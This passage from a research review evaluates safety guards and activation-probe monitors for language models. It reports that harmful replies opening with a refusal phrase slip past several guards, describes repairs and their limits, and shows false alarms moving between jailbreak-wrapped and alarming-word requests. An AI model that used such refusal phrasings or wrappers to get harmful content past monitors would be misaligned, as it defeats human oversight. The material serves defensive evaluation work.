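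The table shows the results on WildGuardTest when the reply starts with a refusal phrase. The failure rate is the same measure as before, over the same 282 harmful replies. The false alarms are for 1,406 safe replies without an added phrase, and are calculated from the paper's F1 scores and detection rates.

| Guard | Components switched off | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
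|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.6% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 2.7% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 4.3% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 69 | 72 |

The repair cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. Before the repair, neutral sentences caused failures on about 4.2% of replies in the same seven guards, so refusals now seem to have little effect beyond that of neutral sentences. The repair also worked on cases outside its training. The average fell from 12.2% to 2.8% for phrases at the end of the reply, and from 25.3% to 6.3% on Aegis2 Test. The guards that report refusals separately still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

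However, false alarms across the seven guards rose from 366 to 566, and the number of harmful replies caught without any added phrase rose from 1,414 to 1,514. Some of the guards had become more likely to flag replies in general, which would reduce failures even if they still relied on the shortcut. This could explain a good part of the improvement in the two Llama Guards, whose false alarms more than doubled. It can't explain much of the improvement in Qwen3Guard 8B, whose failures disappeared while its false alarms rose by three, or in WildGuard, which had 98 fewer failures and 18 more false alarms. Adjusting each guard's threshold to restore its original false-alarm rate would separate the two effects.

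The researchers also used the same three refusal phrases to find the components and to measure these results, so a refusal worded very differently might still cause a repaired guard to let a harmful reply through.

### Repairs for a mixture of unknown features

Fomin tried seven standard repairs on probes that did much worse on held-out datasets than on familiar ones. None of them came close to closing the gap:

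| Repair | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 points |
| Give small datasets moderately more weight | −0.5 points |
| Give every category of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 points |
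| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |

Although the average changes were small, removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference on average, so the effect came from the information in those particular directions.

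Feng and colleagues had an advantage over Fomin because their matched pairs isolated the refusal phrase. Fomin's repairs used only the dataset or category each prompt came from, or information about which features had depended on one dataset. Datasets differ in topic, format, length and type of attack, and some of these differences are real evidence of harm. For example, a repair that removes the features identifying the password-extraction dataset may also remove evidence of a password attack.

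A repair also has to deal with every feature that carries the same information. Removing the shortcut features from Fomin's Llama classifier had little effect, probably because other features still carried that information. Feng and colleagues had only one feature to remove, and the components they found for refusals at the start of a reply also handled refusals elsewhere.

Nor can reweighting or removal close any part of the gap that comes from harder requests or new kinds of attack.

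The two studies also used different measures of success. Feng and colleagues counted failures caused by the feature they had targeted, while Fomin measured accuracy on whole datasets. On WildGuardTest without added phrases, the guards' average F1 score was 75.3% before the repair and 75.0% after it, so by a measure like Fomin's, this successful repair would also have looked like a failure.

### False alarms that move

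A new detector can look better because its errors have moved to items that the test doesn't include. The clearest example is the linear probe described earlier, which coped well with alarming words but badly with jailbreak wrappers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar compared several monitors with the target model's own refusals, setting the threshold on different kinds of harmless request. In each case, the monitor could flag as many of those requests as the model refused. The table gives the median change in the share of harmful requests caught, in percentage points:

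| Monitor | All harmless requests | Jailbreak wrappers only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Small neural network probe | +2.2 | −3.3 | +49.2 |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

The probes did far better than the model's refusals on requests with alarming words but worse on requests with jailbreak wrappers, so testing only one kind would give a misleading comparison. The probes had trained on many harmless requests with alarming words, and had apparently learned that such words are weak evidence of harm without learning the same about elaborate wrappers. Llama Guard 3 had a smaller advantage, but it held on both kinds of request, so it is less likely to have come from shifting errors from one kind to the other.

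The two probes flagged more of the harmless wrapped requests when they read the activations at a later position. With the threshold set on alarming words, they flagged 59% and 65% of these requests when reading the end of the request, and 75% and 84% when reading the last token before the reply.

Misses changed in a similar way. When set to the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals, most activation monitors caught more of the harmful requests that included a persuasive justification than the refusals did. The refusals caught 4.7% of these requests, and the best monitor that read activations at the end of the request caught 26%. But the refusals caught 64.8% of harmful requests altered with slang, misspellings or similar changes, while most monitors reading at that position caught between 30% and 62%.

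Lowering a threshold can also concentrate the new false alarms on one kind of request. Karne measured this for Qwen3Guard before and after training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels of explicitness:

| False alarms on ordinary requests | Alarming words, untouched guard | Alarming words, retrained guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 46.1% |

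At the loosest setting, both guards wrongly flag a tenth of ordinary requests. But the retrained guard also flags nearly half of the harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. This is about four times the untouched guard's rate on such requests.
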